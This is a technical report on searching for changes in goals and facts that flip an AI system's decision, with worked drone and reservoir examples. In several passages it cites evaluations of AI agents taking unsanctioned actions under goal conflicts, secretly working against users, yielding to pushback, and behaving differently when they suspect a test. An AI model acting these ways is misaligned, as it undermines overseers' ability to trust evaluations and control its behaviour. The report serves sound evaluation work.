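# How to search for changes in goals and facts that would flip an AI system's decision

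## What is varied, and what counts as a flipped decision

An AI system's choice among options depends on the goals it pursues and the facts it takes to be true. A stress test varies those goals and facts to find changes that flip the decision, meaning that the system chooses a different option. Decision analysts use a similar method, called sensitivity analysis, to check whether a ranking of road schemes survives a change in the importance of cost. Safety engineers also do this when they search a simulator for weather or traffic that makes an aircraft or a car fail. The search is harder with AI systems because there may be many uncertain goals and facts, each test can cost money, and some systems have no internal model that a tester can inspect.

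*Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026), an introduction to the field for mathematicians, splits an agent into a utility function, which assigns a number to each course of events, and a world-model, which gives the chances of what the agent will observe and what its actions will cause. In Levine's example, a delivery drone with a bad goal delivers a bomb, while one with a harmless goal leaves a pizza in highway traffic because its map marks the highway as the delivery address. Either a bad goal or a false belief can lead to harm, so a test has to vary both goals and facts.

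A *factor* is one uncertain element of this model that the tester can vary. Goal factors are weights, priorities or constraints, and world-state factors are facts, measurements or probabilities. Different people usually supply the two kinds. For example, the UK Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024) takes the performance of each option from objective evidence or subject experts, and the weights from the stakeholders in the decision. If a decision depends on a river gauge reading, someone can check the gauge, but someone with authority has to settle a weight.

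### The margin

Suppose the system scores every option on every goal, multiplies each score by the weight of the goal, and adds up. Morton, in *Multiattribute value elicitation*, describes a sum of this sort as the typical form in multiattribute value theory, a standard method for choosing between options with several objectives. Write wₖ for the weight on goal k, and vₖ(a, s) for how well option a serves that goal when the facts are s. If a is the option chosen in the nominal case (the model as first given) and b is its best rival, the margin is

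M(w, s) = Σₖ wₖ × [vₖ(a, s) − vₖ(b, s)]

The facts affect the decision through the outcomes. Where a fact is a probability, vₖ is an expected value. Option a stays fixed throughout the test, and b is whichever rival currently scores highest. The decision flips when the margin reaches zero.

Take a drone that chooses between a direct route and a detour:

| Goal | Weight | Direct route | Detour | Difference | Weight × difference |
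|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | +0.5 | +0.3 |
| Safety | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.8 | −0.5 | −0.2 |

The margin is 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1, so the drone flies direct. Roboticists use the same breakdown to explain behaviour. *A Closer Look at Reward Decomposition for High-Level Robotic Explanations* (2023) subtracts one action's value from another's for each component of the reward, to show why one action is preferred.

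A weighted sum lets a good score on one goal make up for a bad score on another. The government guide notes this, and adds that an analyst can set an absolute minimum on a criterion and exclude any option below it before scoring. Constraints like that make the margin a poor warning of a flip. For example, the direct route may keep a large lead until the wind reaches the speed at which a safety rule excludes it.

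### Flips, flip regions and interactions

A *setting* assigns a value to every factor. A *run* is one execution of the system at one setting, and we measure search effort by the number of runs. A *flip* is a change from the nominal decision, and the *flip region* is the set of settings that produce a flip.

Sometimes a single inequality describes the region. *Using simulation to incorporate dynamic criteria into multiple criteria decision-making* (2020) reports a choice between options scored on criteria including cost, local jobs, queues and customer satisfaction. The analysts shifted the scores by up to 10% in either direction, 10,000 times, and in a last round shifted the weights as well. The preferred option was generally stable. It would lose only if the weight on cost exceeded the combined weights on local jobs, two measures of queuing and customer satisfaction. The analysis could include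 10,000 recalculations because a weighted sum takes very little computation.

A flipped decision can be correct. For example, a drone should change its route when a storm closes the direct one, and it would be worrying if it didn't. A person therefore still has to judge whether each flip the search finds is right.

Now suppose gusts lower the direct route's safety score from 0.3 to 0.1. This change alone cuts the drone's margin from 0.1 to 0.02. Raising the weight on safety from 0.4 to 0.5 in calm air, with the weight on speed unchanged, cuts the margin to 0.05. Both changes together bring it to −0.05, and the drone takes the detour. If the two effects simply added, the margin would be −0.03. The extra drop of 0.02 is due to an *interaction*, which means that the effect of changing one factor depends on the value of another. Raising the weight lowers the margin more in gusts because the weight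 multiplies a larger difference between the routes' safety scores. The order of an interaction is the number of factors involved, in this case two.

The −0.03 would also have been a flip. Several small pushes in the same direction can add up to a flip without any interaction, so a flip that needs two changes is not by itself evidence of an interaction. However, the formula multiplies weights by outcomes, so goal factors and world-state factors will often interact somewhat even in a system that only adds up scores.

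### Planners and language-model agents

Here, "model perturbation" means editing the decision model, which is the goals and the facts. The tester leaves any neural network unchanged. In machine learning, the term can also mean adding random noise to a network's weights. Below, "weight" means the importance of a goal.

An explicit planner stores its goals and facts as data. The tester changes an entry, solves the problem again and reads the new choice, usually along with the margin. The tester can be sure that the planner has registered the change. *Contrastive Explanation* (2018) gives a small example with three possible goals. The planner picks action 1 when goals 1 and 3 are active. For it to pick action 2 instead, goal 1 would have to be inactive and goal 2 active.

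To vary a language-model agent's goals and facts, the tester edits text: the instructions, the documents in the agent's environment, and the records its tools return. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, describes 11 test environments, most of them office scenarios, built around 12 factors that could be varied largely independently. These factors included whether the system prompt gave the AI a goal, whether the AI's values conflicted with those of the humans, and whether a forbidden action would achieve anything. The team collected 628,653 samples from 23 models. When a stated goal or a goal conflict had a clear effect, that effect was the expected increase in unsanctioned behaviour 92% of the time. Whether the action would work made little difference. That could mean consequences had little influence on the models' decisions,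 but the team had written those edits more subtly than the others and did not know whether the models' beliefs matched them, since editing a fact in the text does not guarantee that the agent believes it.

A model can read a changed fact correctly and still not act on it. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*, tested fast models that choose from a supplied list of actions without writing out any reasoning. In one experiment, they changed a single field in a customer-service record so that company policy required a different action. Four of the models answered every factual question about the edited records correctly, yet they changed the action in only 22% to 57% of the matched cases. The most responsive model in the study reached 72%. On a separate set of cases with explicit rules, ordinary code that applied the rules to four models' own answers about the facts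 picked the right action at least 96% of the time. So when an edit fails to flip a planner's decision, the margin was large enough to absorb it, but with a language-model agent, it's also possible that the edit had no influence on the choice.

These agents can also change their decisions without any edit. Li and colleagues found that one commercial model, rerun five days later, made the same decision in 96.3% of 2,783 cases. The *noise floor* is how often the decision changes when the same setting is rerun, and flips after an edit are informative only when compared with it. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, made this comparison with a matched control. They studied how often models abandon an answer when a user pushes back, and they replayed every conversation with the pushback deleted and everything else identical to the byte. They counted only the difference between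 the two versions as the effect of the pushback.

A language model does not report its margin, but their work also suggests a substitute, which is to ask the same question repeatedly. They drew 21 answers to each of 240 moral questions. On questions where at least four answers went to the minority side, a fairly confident opposing opinion moved the models about 40 percentage points more than on questions where all 21 agreed. A split vote therefore behaves much like a small margin. A unanimous vote does not guarantee that a decision will hold, since one model still gave way 17.5 percentage points more often than its control on questions it had answered the same way every time.

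Rewording or reordering a prompt is different from changing the goals or facts in it. In *Characterizing the Robustness of Black-Box LLM Planners Under Perturbed Observations*, Chakraborty, Pohovey and colleagues (2025) put language models in charge of a simulated car and changed the driving style in the prompt, the sensor readings, and the order of the details. Driving style is a goal factor and a sensor reading is a world-state factor. The order of the details is neither, so a decision that changes with it counts as noise.

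Flips can reveal some of an agent's beliefs if its utility is known. Levine describes an agent choosing between two treatments, where a hidden condition determines which one works. An experimenter sets the probability of the condition and changes it gradually. An agent that chooses optimally switches at the probability where the two treatments have equal expected utility, and the experimenter can use that probability to work out what the agent implicitly assumes about the treatments' effects. If the agent's utility is unknown, the same behaviour fits many combinations of goals and world-models, so a flip shows which edits change the decision but not why.

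### Three questions a search may answer

The search for flips closely resembles a problem in safety engineering. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, describe three tasks for a tester who can feed inputs to a system and watch the outputs but cannot reason about its insides. Replace "the system violates a safety property" with "the decision differs from the nominal one" and each has a counterpart here:

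| Question | What the search returns | Counterpart in safety validation |
|---|---|---|
| Does any flip exist? | Any one setting in the flip region | Falsification |
| Which flip is nearest? | The setting in the flip region closest to the nominal case | Most-likely failure analysis |
| How large is the flip region? | The share of all allowed settings that lie in it | Failure probability estimation |

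The nearest flip is also the most likely one if settings become less probable the further they lie from the nominal case. But which flip is nearest depends on how distance is measured. To flip the drone's decision by changing one weight, the tester can raise the weight on safety from 0.4 to 0.6 or cut the weight on speed from 0.6 to 0.4. Both weights change by 0.2, but the first rises by half and the second falls by a third. *A Framework for Evaluating the Siting of Fusion Power* (2026), which ranks retired coal sites in the United States, measures changes as percentages. For each criterion, it divides the gap between two sites' overall scores by the gap between their scores on that criterion, and expresses the result as a percentage of the current weight. If a weight would have to fall by more than 100%, changing that weight alone cannot reverse the two sites' ranking.

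A formula like that requires the scores. Without them, the tester has to search, and a number that falls as a flip gets closer helps guide the search. Corso and colleagues describe such a number for safety tests, called robustness, which is large when the system stays far from a violation, near zero when it comes close, and negative once it has failed. The margin can be used in the same way to search for flipped decisions.

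Answering one question can leave the others open. Searches for any failure tend to settle on a single one and leave the rest of the space unexplored, according to *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024). *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) argues for estimating the size of the failure region first, because doing so also finds individual failures, and the most likely of them is then easy to identify. This works when the sampling reaches the region. If the region and the budget are both small, the estimate may be zero, which leaves all three questions unanswered because a limited number of runs without a flip does not prove that there are none.

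Three families of search draw on the same budget. One-at-a-time testing changes one factor from its nominal value, restores it, and then changes the next. A chain makes each setting by changing the previous one, either along a planned path or in response to earlier results. Chakraborty and colleagues did the latter with a tree search over edits to the driving prompt. A space-filling design spreads settings over the whole range of all the factors. *Uncovering Systemic and Environment Errors in Autonomous Systems Using Differential Testing* (Mehta, Anand and colleagues, 2025) generated test environments for autonomous agents this way.

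### A reservoir with ten uncertain factors

This report compares them using one invented example. An AI system decides whether to hold water in a reservoir or release it, and in the nominal case it holds the water. Four goal factors are uncertain: the weights on flood protection, irrigation supply, power generation and river ecology. Six world-state factors are also uncertain: the reservoir level, the forecast inflow, the chance of a storm, the wetness of the soil upstream, the river level downstream and the demand for water later in the season.

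Each factor runs from −1 to 1, with 0 as its nominal value. Positive values are those an engineer would expect to favour release. They mean a heavier weight on flood protection (factor 1) and a lighter weight on irrigation supply (factor 2), since irrigation is a reason to keep water back.

The system follows one of two rules. Under Rule A, which is additive, the margin of "hold" over "release" is

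M = 0.9 − 0.2 × (x₁ + x₂ + … + x₁₀)

where x₁ to x₁₀ are the values of the ten factors. Every factor counts equally and none affects the influence of another. That is tidier than a real weighted sum, in which weights multiply outcomes.

Rule B is a pure interaction between two factors. The system releases water only if factor 1 is above 0.5 and factor 2 is below −0.5. Otherwise it holds the water, and the margin stays at its nominal value. The other eight factors have no effect. A system might behave like this if a conflict between two heavily weighted goals, flood protection and irrigation, triggered a fallback routine that opens the gates.

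The tester knows neither rule. A run of the nominal case returns "hold" under both.

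## Choosing the factors, their ranges and the combinations to allow

The reservoir's ten factors were given in advance, each with a range from −1 to 1. A real tester starts with something vaguer, such as a suspicion that the forecast is wrong or a dispute between farmers and the town downstream, and has to turn it into factors and ranges. The search can only find flips inside the space these choices define. Under Rule B, for example, if the tester limits the weight on flood protection to between −0.5 and 0.5, the search excludes the whole flip region.

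### Listing the factors and giving them ranges

For an explicit planner, the tester can draw candidate factors from the formula for the margin, taking every weight and every fact that affects an outcome. A language-model agent has no such formula, so the tester has to go through its instructions and documents and look at what changed decisions in earlier studies. Järviniemi and colleagues drew their 12 factors from prior work and gave each between two levels (whether the prompt stated a goal) and eight (what the prompt claimed about who could read the model's reasoning). For comparison, they also included factors with little obvious bearing on the decision, such as the calendar date. They found it hard to design environments in which all 12 factors made sense, and thought this was the main limit on how many different environments they could build.

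Every range needs a stated source. Four of the reservoir's could look like this, with invented numbers:

| Factor | −1 | 0 | 1 | Source of the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on flood protection | 20 points | 40 points | 60 points | Lowest and highest weights given by members of the river board |
| Weight on irrigation supply | 60 points | 40 points | 20 points | The same |
| Reservoir level | 78% full | 80% full | 82% full | Stated error of the gauge |
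| Forecast inflow | 150 m³/s | 200 m³/s | 250 m³/s | Forecaster's errors over ten years |

Recording the source of each range lets a reader tell what "no flip" would mean. If the decision stays the same across the whole range for the reservoir level, the gauge's normal error wouldn't change it, but a broken gauge might. The ranges also set the scale for distance. In the table, a change of 2 percentage points in reservoir level counts as much as a change of 50 m³/s in inflow. If the tester doubled the range for inflow, the same 50 m³/s would count half as much, and a different flip could become the nearest.

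A tester who picks a few levels instead of a continuous range will miss flips that happen only between those levels. The number of levels can also distort comparisons between factors. Järviniemi and colleagues point out that their importance score is naturally higher for factors with many values, because it adds up the effects of all of a factor's values.

Entries that cannot change independently should become one factor. If the control room calculates the forecast inflow from the chance of a storm and the wetness of the soil, changing the inflow while those two stay fixed would describe only a calculation error. The tester can drop inflow from the list or keep it with a narrower range that covers such errors.

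If the weights must sum to one, there is one fewer factor to vary, because the last weight follows from the others. In the drone example, raising the weight on safety from 0.4 to 0.5 then lowers the weight on speed from 0.6 to 0.5, and the margin reaches zero. When each weight could move alone, a flip took a change of 0.2. The reservoir example keeps four separate weights, on the assumption that the system uses each one as entered. If the system rescaled them to sum to one, there would be nine free factors instead of ten.

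How the tester adjusts the other weights also matters. If raising the weight on flood protection lowers the other three in proportion, that change alone can never raise the weights on both flood protection and irrigation, which is the combination that triggers Rule B.

### Impossible and implausible combinations

Setting each factor's range separately treats the factors as independent, and the resulting space usually contains impossible combinations. Suppose a tester lets the chance of any storm and the chance of a severe storm both run from 0 to 100%. A severe storm cannot be more likely than a storm of any kind, so half of this space is impossible. If the tester adds the chance of an extreme storm with the same range, only a sixth of the space is valid, because an extreme storm cannot be more likely than a severe one.

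Other combinations are possible but unlikely, such as a near-certain storm with a very low forecast inflow. The tester can exclude these or weight them by likelihood.

Testers should normally exclude impossible settings, because a flip found in one wastes a run. Covering arrays, which are lists of settings that include every combination of values for any few factors, can take these exclusions as constraints. However, a faulty sensor can give a system contradictory information, so testers who are worried about faulty sensors should keep some impossible combinations to represent inputs the system might receive.

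Excluding unlikely settings is riskier, because a rare combination may be the one that causes a disaster. When testing whether any flip exists, it's better to leave them in and say how unlikely each flip is. Weighting settings by likelihood can greatly change the estimated size of the flip region. Suppose a tester runs 100 settings and finds 10 flips, 8 of them among 20 settings that an expert considers a tenth as likely as the rest. The flip region is 10% of the settings if all count equally, but 3.4% (2.8 out of 82) if they are weighted by likelihood. The expert's "a tenth" is a guess, so both figures belong in the results.

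*When Successful Strategies Fail* (2026) changes the environments of agents that work through a command line. Each changed condition gets one score from 1 to 5 for whether it could arise in practice and another for how faithfully the test reproduces it. The researchers did not use the scores to exclude conditions, so unlikely ones stayed in the test, and the results could be grouped by plausibility afterwards. *SchemeArena* (2026) tests whether agents secretly work against the people they serve, using scenarios assembled from components such as a role, a short-term task and a long-term goal. In a check of 200 random scenarios, the average realism score was 3.21 out of 4, and a separate yes-or-no score recorded whether the parts fitted together. Both projects used a language model as the judge, so the ratings are better for spotting bad scenarios than for estimating how likely a scenario is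 in practice.

A setting can also be possible but leave the agent with no acceptable plan. In *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*, Jiang and Tang (2026) forbade flights and then had a user ask for a trip that only a flight could complete before the deadline. The agent should refuse such a task, and an independent planner can help distinguish failures caused by impossible tasks from the agent's own errors.

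### Deciding in advance which flips would be faults

A relevant change in the facts should alter the decision, and an irrelevant change should not. Li and colleagues tested both with minimal pairs, which are two versions of a case that differ in one detail. They edited only the last observation the environment had reported to the agent. An edit counted as relevant if it changed which action was correct. In ALFWorld, a simulated household described in text, three models changed their decision after 91% to 96% of the relevant edits, and two others did so after 79% and 71%. All five kept their decision after 89% to 97% of the irrelevant edits.

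The irrelevant edits show how often a model changes its decision when it has no reason to. One commercial system changed its decision after 64% of the relevant edits but also after 20% of the irrelevant ones, so nearly a third of the changes after relevant edits could have happened after any edit. By contrast, the model that responded best to the customer-service edits never changed its decision after an irrelevant one. These rates don't measure whether the new decisions were right.

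The tester can use the same distinction to label flips. Before the search, the tester lists the acceptable decisions for each setting. A decision that is not on the list for its setting is a fault, whether the system flipped to it or kept it from the nominal setting.

Nobody can label thousands of settings by hand, but a few general rules cover most of them. Changing an irrelevant factor should leave the list of acceptable decisions the same. A reservoir engineer might add a threshold, for instance that "release" is the only acceptable decision once the reservoir is 95% full and a storm is likely. Giving the system more reason to hold water should also never make it switch from holding water to releasing it.

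Rule B breaks the instruction about direction. With factor 1 at 0.8 and factor 2 at 0, the system holds the water. Moving factor 2 to −0.8 puts more weight on irrigation, which favours holding, yet the system releases the water. The tester can call this a fault without deciding what the system should do when both goals are heavily weighted. Rule A never breaks this instruction, so to judge its flips the tester needs a threshold from someone who knows the reservoir.

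The list should allow more than one decision where several are reasonable. When Li and colleagues recalculated the best plans in their simulators, they found that between 5% and 42% of a system's "wrong" decisions were as good as those in the answer key, depending on the system and the simulator.

Labels written after the search are less trustworthy, because it's easy to find a good reason for a flip once it has happened. In one environment built by Järviniemi and colleagues, an assistant was supposed to send an email opposing an urgent purchase, and failing to send it counted as unsanctioned. Recent Claude models almost never failed to send it when the AI's values and the humans' agreed. When the values conflicted, they often asked the user for clarification instead of sending it. The researchers thought this might be a benign response to a tense situation. Someone labelling that test in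 advance would have had to decide whether asking was acceptable.

### Measuring the noise floor

Before changing any factor, the tester should run the nominal case many times. The most common decision becomes the nominal decision, and the share of runs that differ from it estimates the noise floor. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) samples several answers to the original prompt and several to the changed one, and counts a flip only if the most common answers differ.

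Suppose the noise floor is 2% and the tester tries 300 settings once each. Even if no change of setting has any effect, the expected number of flips is

300 × 0.02 = 6

If each of 300 single runs has an independent 2% chance of producing a false flip, the tester should expect 6 false flips on average, and usually between 2 and 11. The chance of at least one is 1 − 0.98³⁰⁰, or 99.8%. A tester who reports 6 flips may therefore have found no real ones. Running each candidate flip again would help, but the reruns use up part of the same testing budget.

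Measuring a low noise floor takes many runs. If 100 repeats all give the same decision, the true rate of different decisions could still be about 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Lowering that limit to 1% takes 300 identical results, as many runs as the search itself.

Language models have a setting called temperature, which controls how randomly they choose words. Lowering it to zero reduces the variation between runs but doesn't eliminate it. Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks*, ran 150 short tool-use tasks ten times each at temperature zero. The result switched between right and wrong at least once on 0.7% to 2.7% of the tasks, depending on the model. Results on longer tasks are less stable. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, repeated web-research and customer-service tasks five times with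 15 models, at temperature zero where the model allowed it, and found that agents that could solve a task often failed it on another attempt.

The noise floor also depends on what counts as the decision. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, ran 19 tasks ten times each on six models at the default temperature. The order in which the agents used tools scored 0.87 for consistency, where 1 means identical, and the details they entered into those tools scored 0.69. Their final messages matched word for word less than 5% of the time. For the reservoir, the tester should check whether the system chose "hold" or "release" and ignore how it words its log.

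Results may vary less between repeated runs in the nominal case than in the rest of the space. Yagubyan found that the score for entered details was 0.52 on ambiguous tasks and 0.72 on clearly specified ones. Settings near the edge of the flip region may be unstable in the same way, so it's worth repeating runs at a few settings away from the nominal case as well.

Scattering repeats of the nominal case among the other runs makes temporary faults in the service easier to notice. *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* (2026) reports that 221 of 4,116 results (5.4%) changed between two runs, and warns that a temporary fault during one of them would have looked just like a higher noise floor.

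Repeating an identical prompt doesn't reveal false flips caused by wording. To change a fact, the tester has to change some words, and the new wording can itself affect the decision. Chen and colleagues made edits that kept the meaning, such as removing extra spaces or adding a generic instruction to use the tools. Average accuracy hardly changed, but the edits changed which tasks the models got right. The typical variation across these edits was 11 to 58 times the variation across reruns of the same prompt.

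*Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* (2026) found a similar gap in an audit of demographic bias. Swapping the order of the answer options flipped 38% to 73% of decisions in several models, while rerunning the audit changed at most 4.2% of their choices. A search should therefore compare the results of editing a fact with those of both unedited reruns and an irrelevant edit of about the same length in the same place.

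### Perturbed scenarios that look like tests

An edit can also make a scenario look artificial, and a language model may behave differently if it suspects a test. Tests already look unusual to these models. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 expressed awareness of an alignment test in 1.2% to 26.8% of samples from two groups of such tests, compared with 0.018% of samples from real use.

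The evidence on how suspecting a test changes a model's behaviour is mixed. *SayDo* (2026) had models control simulated robots. One model acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes where its reasoning mentioned a possible test, compared with 39% of the other episodes. This is only a correlation, since the episodes that made the model suspicious may have differed in other ways.

Other results point the opposite way. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) studied 37 open-weight models and found that presenting harmful requests as hypothetical cut outright refusals by 5.8 percentage points. *Gram* (Lindner, Krakovna and Farquhar, 2026) found that Gemini models misbehaved in about 2% to 3% of simulated runs. Making the environments more realistic and removing nudges towards misbehaviour tended to bring the rate close to zero.

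Suspecting that a scenario isn't real is different from suspecting that it is a safety test, and *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) measures the two separately. A model that thinks its actions have no real effects may take more liberties, so the test would overstate the danger. If the model thinks someone is checking its alignment, it may behave better than usual, and the test would understate the danger. In *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies*, recognising a test usually made Gemini models safer but sometimes made them less safe.

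Changing a factor can also change how strongly a model suspects it is being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues checked this on three Claude models. Introducing a conflict between the AI's values and the humans' made the models more likely to mention being tested, at most doubling the odds. Changes to human oversight, and to whether a forbidden action would work, had effects of similar size. A flip after one of these edits could therefore come from the new goal or fact, or from a stronger suspicion of a test.

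You can't settle which it was by reading the model's reasoning. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison of two Claude models by the UK AI Security Institute. When asked after an interaction, the newer model recognised tests 45.5% of the time, up from 12.5% for the older one, but it brought up being tested unasked only 2.3% of the time, down from 11.0%. Donnelly and colleagues trained a model to mark its answers when it recognised a test, and none of the methods they tried could reliably detect that recognition from the model's internal activity.

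Another check is to show a separate copy of the model a test record and a record of real use, and ask which looks more real. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) used this comparison to measure attempts to make simulated tests more realistic. A copy of one Claude model picked the test record in 26% of comparisons, up from 10% before the changes. A rate of 50% would mean it could not tell the two apart. The more realistic tests drew more concerning behaviour from three models and less from a fourth, but they were also subtler and longer, so realism was not the only thing that had changed.

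The comparison probably overstates what a model notices during a test, because the question reveals that one of the records is artificial, but it is still useful for comparing settings. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) also runs ordinary tasks through the testing software, which separates suspicion caused by the task from suspicion caused by the software. A tester can do the same with the nominal case and an edited one. If the edited version looks much less real than the nominal one, its artificial look could have caused the flip, and the tester should rewrite the edit before counting the flip.

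## Changing one factor at a time

Once the tester has chosen the factors and their ranges, the simplest search is to change one factor, run the system, return the factor to its nominal value and move on to the next. *Why so many published sensitivity analyses are false* (Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues, 2019) criticises how widely modellers rely on this method but also explains its appeal. If only one factor has changed, any change in the output must come from that factor. A model is also less likely to crash when the other factors keep their nominal values.

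Random variation can also change an AI system's output, so the tester should repeat any run in which the decision flips before attributing the flip to the changed factor.

### Cost, ranking and flip thresholds

If each of k factors has one alternative value, the search takes k + 1 runs, one for the nominal case and one for each factor. Testing both ends of every range takes 2k + 1. The reservoir has ten factors, so the searches take 11 and 21 runs. The shorter search is only safe if the tester knows which end could cause a flip. Under Rule B, the system releases water partly because factor 2 is low, but an engineer would expect a low value to favour holding, so a tester who trusted the engineer would try the wrong end.

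The tester can use the runs to rank the factors by how far each one lowers the margin. Medical researchers often show this ranking as a tornado plot, a bar chart with one bar for each factor. The ranking depends on the ranges as well as the system, since a factor with a wide range can move the margin further. If the tester sees only decisions, the factors that don't flip the decision all tie. For a language-model agent, the tester can run each setting several times and use the share of answers that go the other way in place of the margin.

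When a factor does flip the decision, the tester can find the value at which this happens by bisection, which means repeatedly testing the midpoint between a value that flips the decision and one that doesn't. Take the drone from earlier, with its weight on speed fixed at 0.6. It flies direct when the weight on safety is 0.4 and takes the detour when that weight is 1.0:

| Weight on safety | Decision | The threshold lies between |
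|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | Detour | 0.4 and 0.7 |
| 0.55 | Direct | 0.55 and 0.7 |
| 0.625 | Detour | 0.55 and 0.625 |
| 0.5875 | Direct | 0.5875 and 0.625 |

The true threshold is 0.6. Each run halves the remaining interval, so seven runs narrow it to less than 1% of its original width. If the tester can read the margin and knows that it changes linearly with the weight, bisection is unnecessary. The margin is 0.1 at a weight of 0.4 and −0.2 at a weight of 1.0, so it reaches zero a third of the way between those weights, at 0.6.

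Bisection can go wrong in two ways. If a system releases water only when the reservoir level is between 0.3 and 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, runs at the two ends give the same decision and don't reveal the flip. A language-model agent may also give different answers to the same question near a threshold, and a single unrepresentative answer sends the search into the wrong half. Running each midpoint several times reduces that risk.

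### Why 21 runs miss both flips in the reservoir

All 21 runs on the reservoir return "hold", whichever rule the system follows. Under Rule A, moving one factor to 1 lowers the margin from 0.9 to 0.7, and moving it to −1 raises the margin to 1.1. The lowest margin in the whole search is therefore 0.7, which looks comfortable. But moving five factors to 1 together gives

M = 0.9 − 0.2 × 5 = −0.1

and the system releases the water. With four factors the margin would still be 0.1.

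The factors in Rule A don't interact, but changing them one at a time still misses the flip. The decision flips only when it crosses a threshold, and each single change moves it only part of the way there. So even if a tester could prove that the factors never interact, 21 unchanged decisions would not rule out a flip from several changes together.

Reading the margins would help under Rule A. Changing any one factor lowers the margin by at most 0.2, so if the effects add up, changing five is enough to erase the 0.9 margin, and one more run would confirm it. Saltelli and colleagues found that some analysts don't add up the effects and instead report the lowest and highest outputs from single changes as the full range of uncertainty. For Rule A that range would be 0.7 to 1.1, whereas the margin can go from −1.1 to 2.9.

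The margins don't help under Rule B either, because the margin is 0.9 in every run. All ten factors therefore show zero effect, and a tester who dropped the factors with no measured effect would drop the two that matter. *Most published sensitivity analyses are wrong* (2016), an article by Saltelli in UABDivulga, gives a chemical example in which a reaction may become explosive only at a particular combination of inputs, which single changes never reach.

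### The ball inside the box

Saltelli and Annoni (2010), in *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis*, offer a geometric argument that they call "possibly definitive". The possible settings form a box with the nominal case at its centre. The box is a square for two factors, a cube for three, and ten-dimensional for ten. Moving one factor to the end of its range reaches the middle of a face, never a corner. These midpoints all lie on the surface of a ball that just touches the faces.

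For an even number of factors k, the ball's share of the box is

(π/4)^(k/2) ÷ (k/2)!

where the exclamation mark means a factorial, so 5! = 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120. With two factors the ball is a circle in a square and fills 78.5% of it. With ten factors it fills about 0.25%. Saltelli and colleagues conclude that changing one factor at a time in ten dimensions leaves more than 99.75% of the space unexplored. They add that even this is generous, because the runs lie on a cross through the centre and most of the ball is untested as well.

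The argument does prove that the runs stay near the centre while most of the space is farther out. With ranges from −1 to 1, changing one factor moves at most 1 away from the nominal case. The 1,024 corners of the ten-factor box are each √10, or about 3.2, away, and the search tests none of them. Under Rule A, the nearest flip has all ten factors at 0.45, which puts it about 1.4 away, outside the ball.

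However, the 0.25% figure depends entirely on the shape drawn around the 21 points. The smallest box with sides parallel to the axes that contains all of them is the whole space, which would give 100%. The points themselves have no volume, no matter how the tester arranges them, so neither percentage is the share of settings that the search has examined.

The chance of finding a flip isn't 0.25% either, because it depends on how the factors affect the decision. If a system released water whenever the reservoir level was above 0.5, the flip region would fill a quarter of the box, nearly all of it outside the ball, and a single change would find it. Rule B's flip region begins about 0.7 from the centre, well inside the ball, but the search misses it. For some systems, the tester knows enough about how the factors affect the decision to draw conclusions about settings between the ones tested.

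### What unflipped changes can guarantee

Suppose the facts are fixed, the uncertain factors are all goal weights, and the system scores options with a weighted sum. Write M for the margin of the chosen option over one particular rival. Let w and w′ be two sets of weights at which the chosen option wins, and mix them in any proportion λ between 0 and 1. Since M is linear in the weights,

M(λw + (1 − λ)w′) = λM(w) + (1 − λ)M(w′)

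Both terms on the right are at least zero, so the left side is too. The same holds for every other rival, so the chosen option also wins or ties at every mixture of the two sets of weights. The weights that favour an option therefore form a *convex set*, meaning it contains the straight line between any two of its points.

The margin over the best rival is the smallest of these separate margins. A minimum of linear functions is concave, which means that between any two points it never falls below the straight line joining its values there. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Lecture 12*, on linear programming, gives the same result for how the lowest achievable cost depends on prices. If a tester finds a large margin at two points, the margin is therefore also large everywhere between them.

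A few unflipped runs can thus certify infinitely many settings. To see how many, give each factor one alternative value and rescale it so that the nominal value is 0 and the alternative is 1. Mixing the nominal case with the k single changes produces every setting whose values add up to 1 or less. The share of the box that this covers can be built up one factor at a time:

1. With two factors, the certified settings form a triangle that fills half the square.
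2. A third factor turns the triangle into the base of a pyramid whose tip is the third single change. A pyramid has a third of the volume of a block with the same base and height, so the share is 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6.
3. In k dimensions, the slice at a distance t from the tip is t^(k−1) times the size of the base. Adding up the slices from t = 0 to t = 1 gives 1/k of the base times the height, so the kth factor multiplies the share by 1/k.

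The certified share is therefore

1/2 × 1/3 × … × 1/k = 1/k!

Testing both ends of each range certifies the same share of the box. The nominal case is then in the middle, and splitting each range there gives 2^k smaller boxes, each with a certified piece of this shape in the corner at the nominal case. If each factor runs from −1 to 1, with the nominal case at 0, a setting is certified when the absolute values of its factors add up to 1 or less.

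| Uncertain factors | Runs, both ends | Ball's share of the box | Certified share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 78.5% | 1/2 |
| 3 | 7 | 52.4% | 1/6 |
| 5 | 11 | 16.4% | 1/120 |
| 10 | 21 | 0.25% | 1/3,628,800 |

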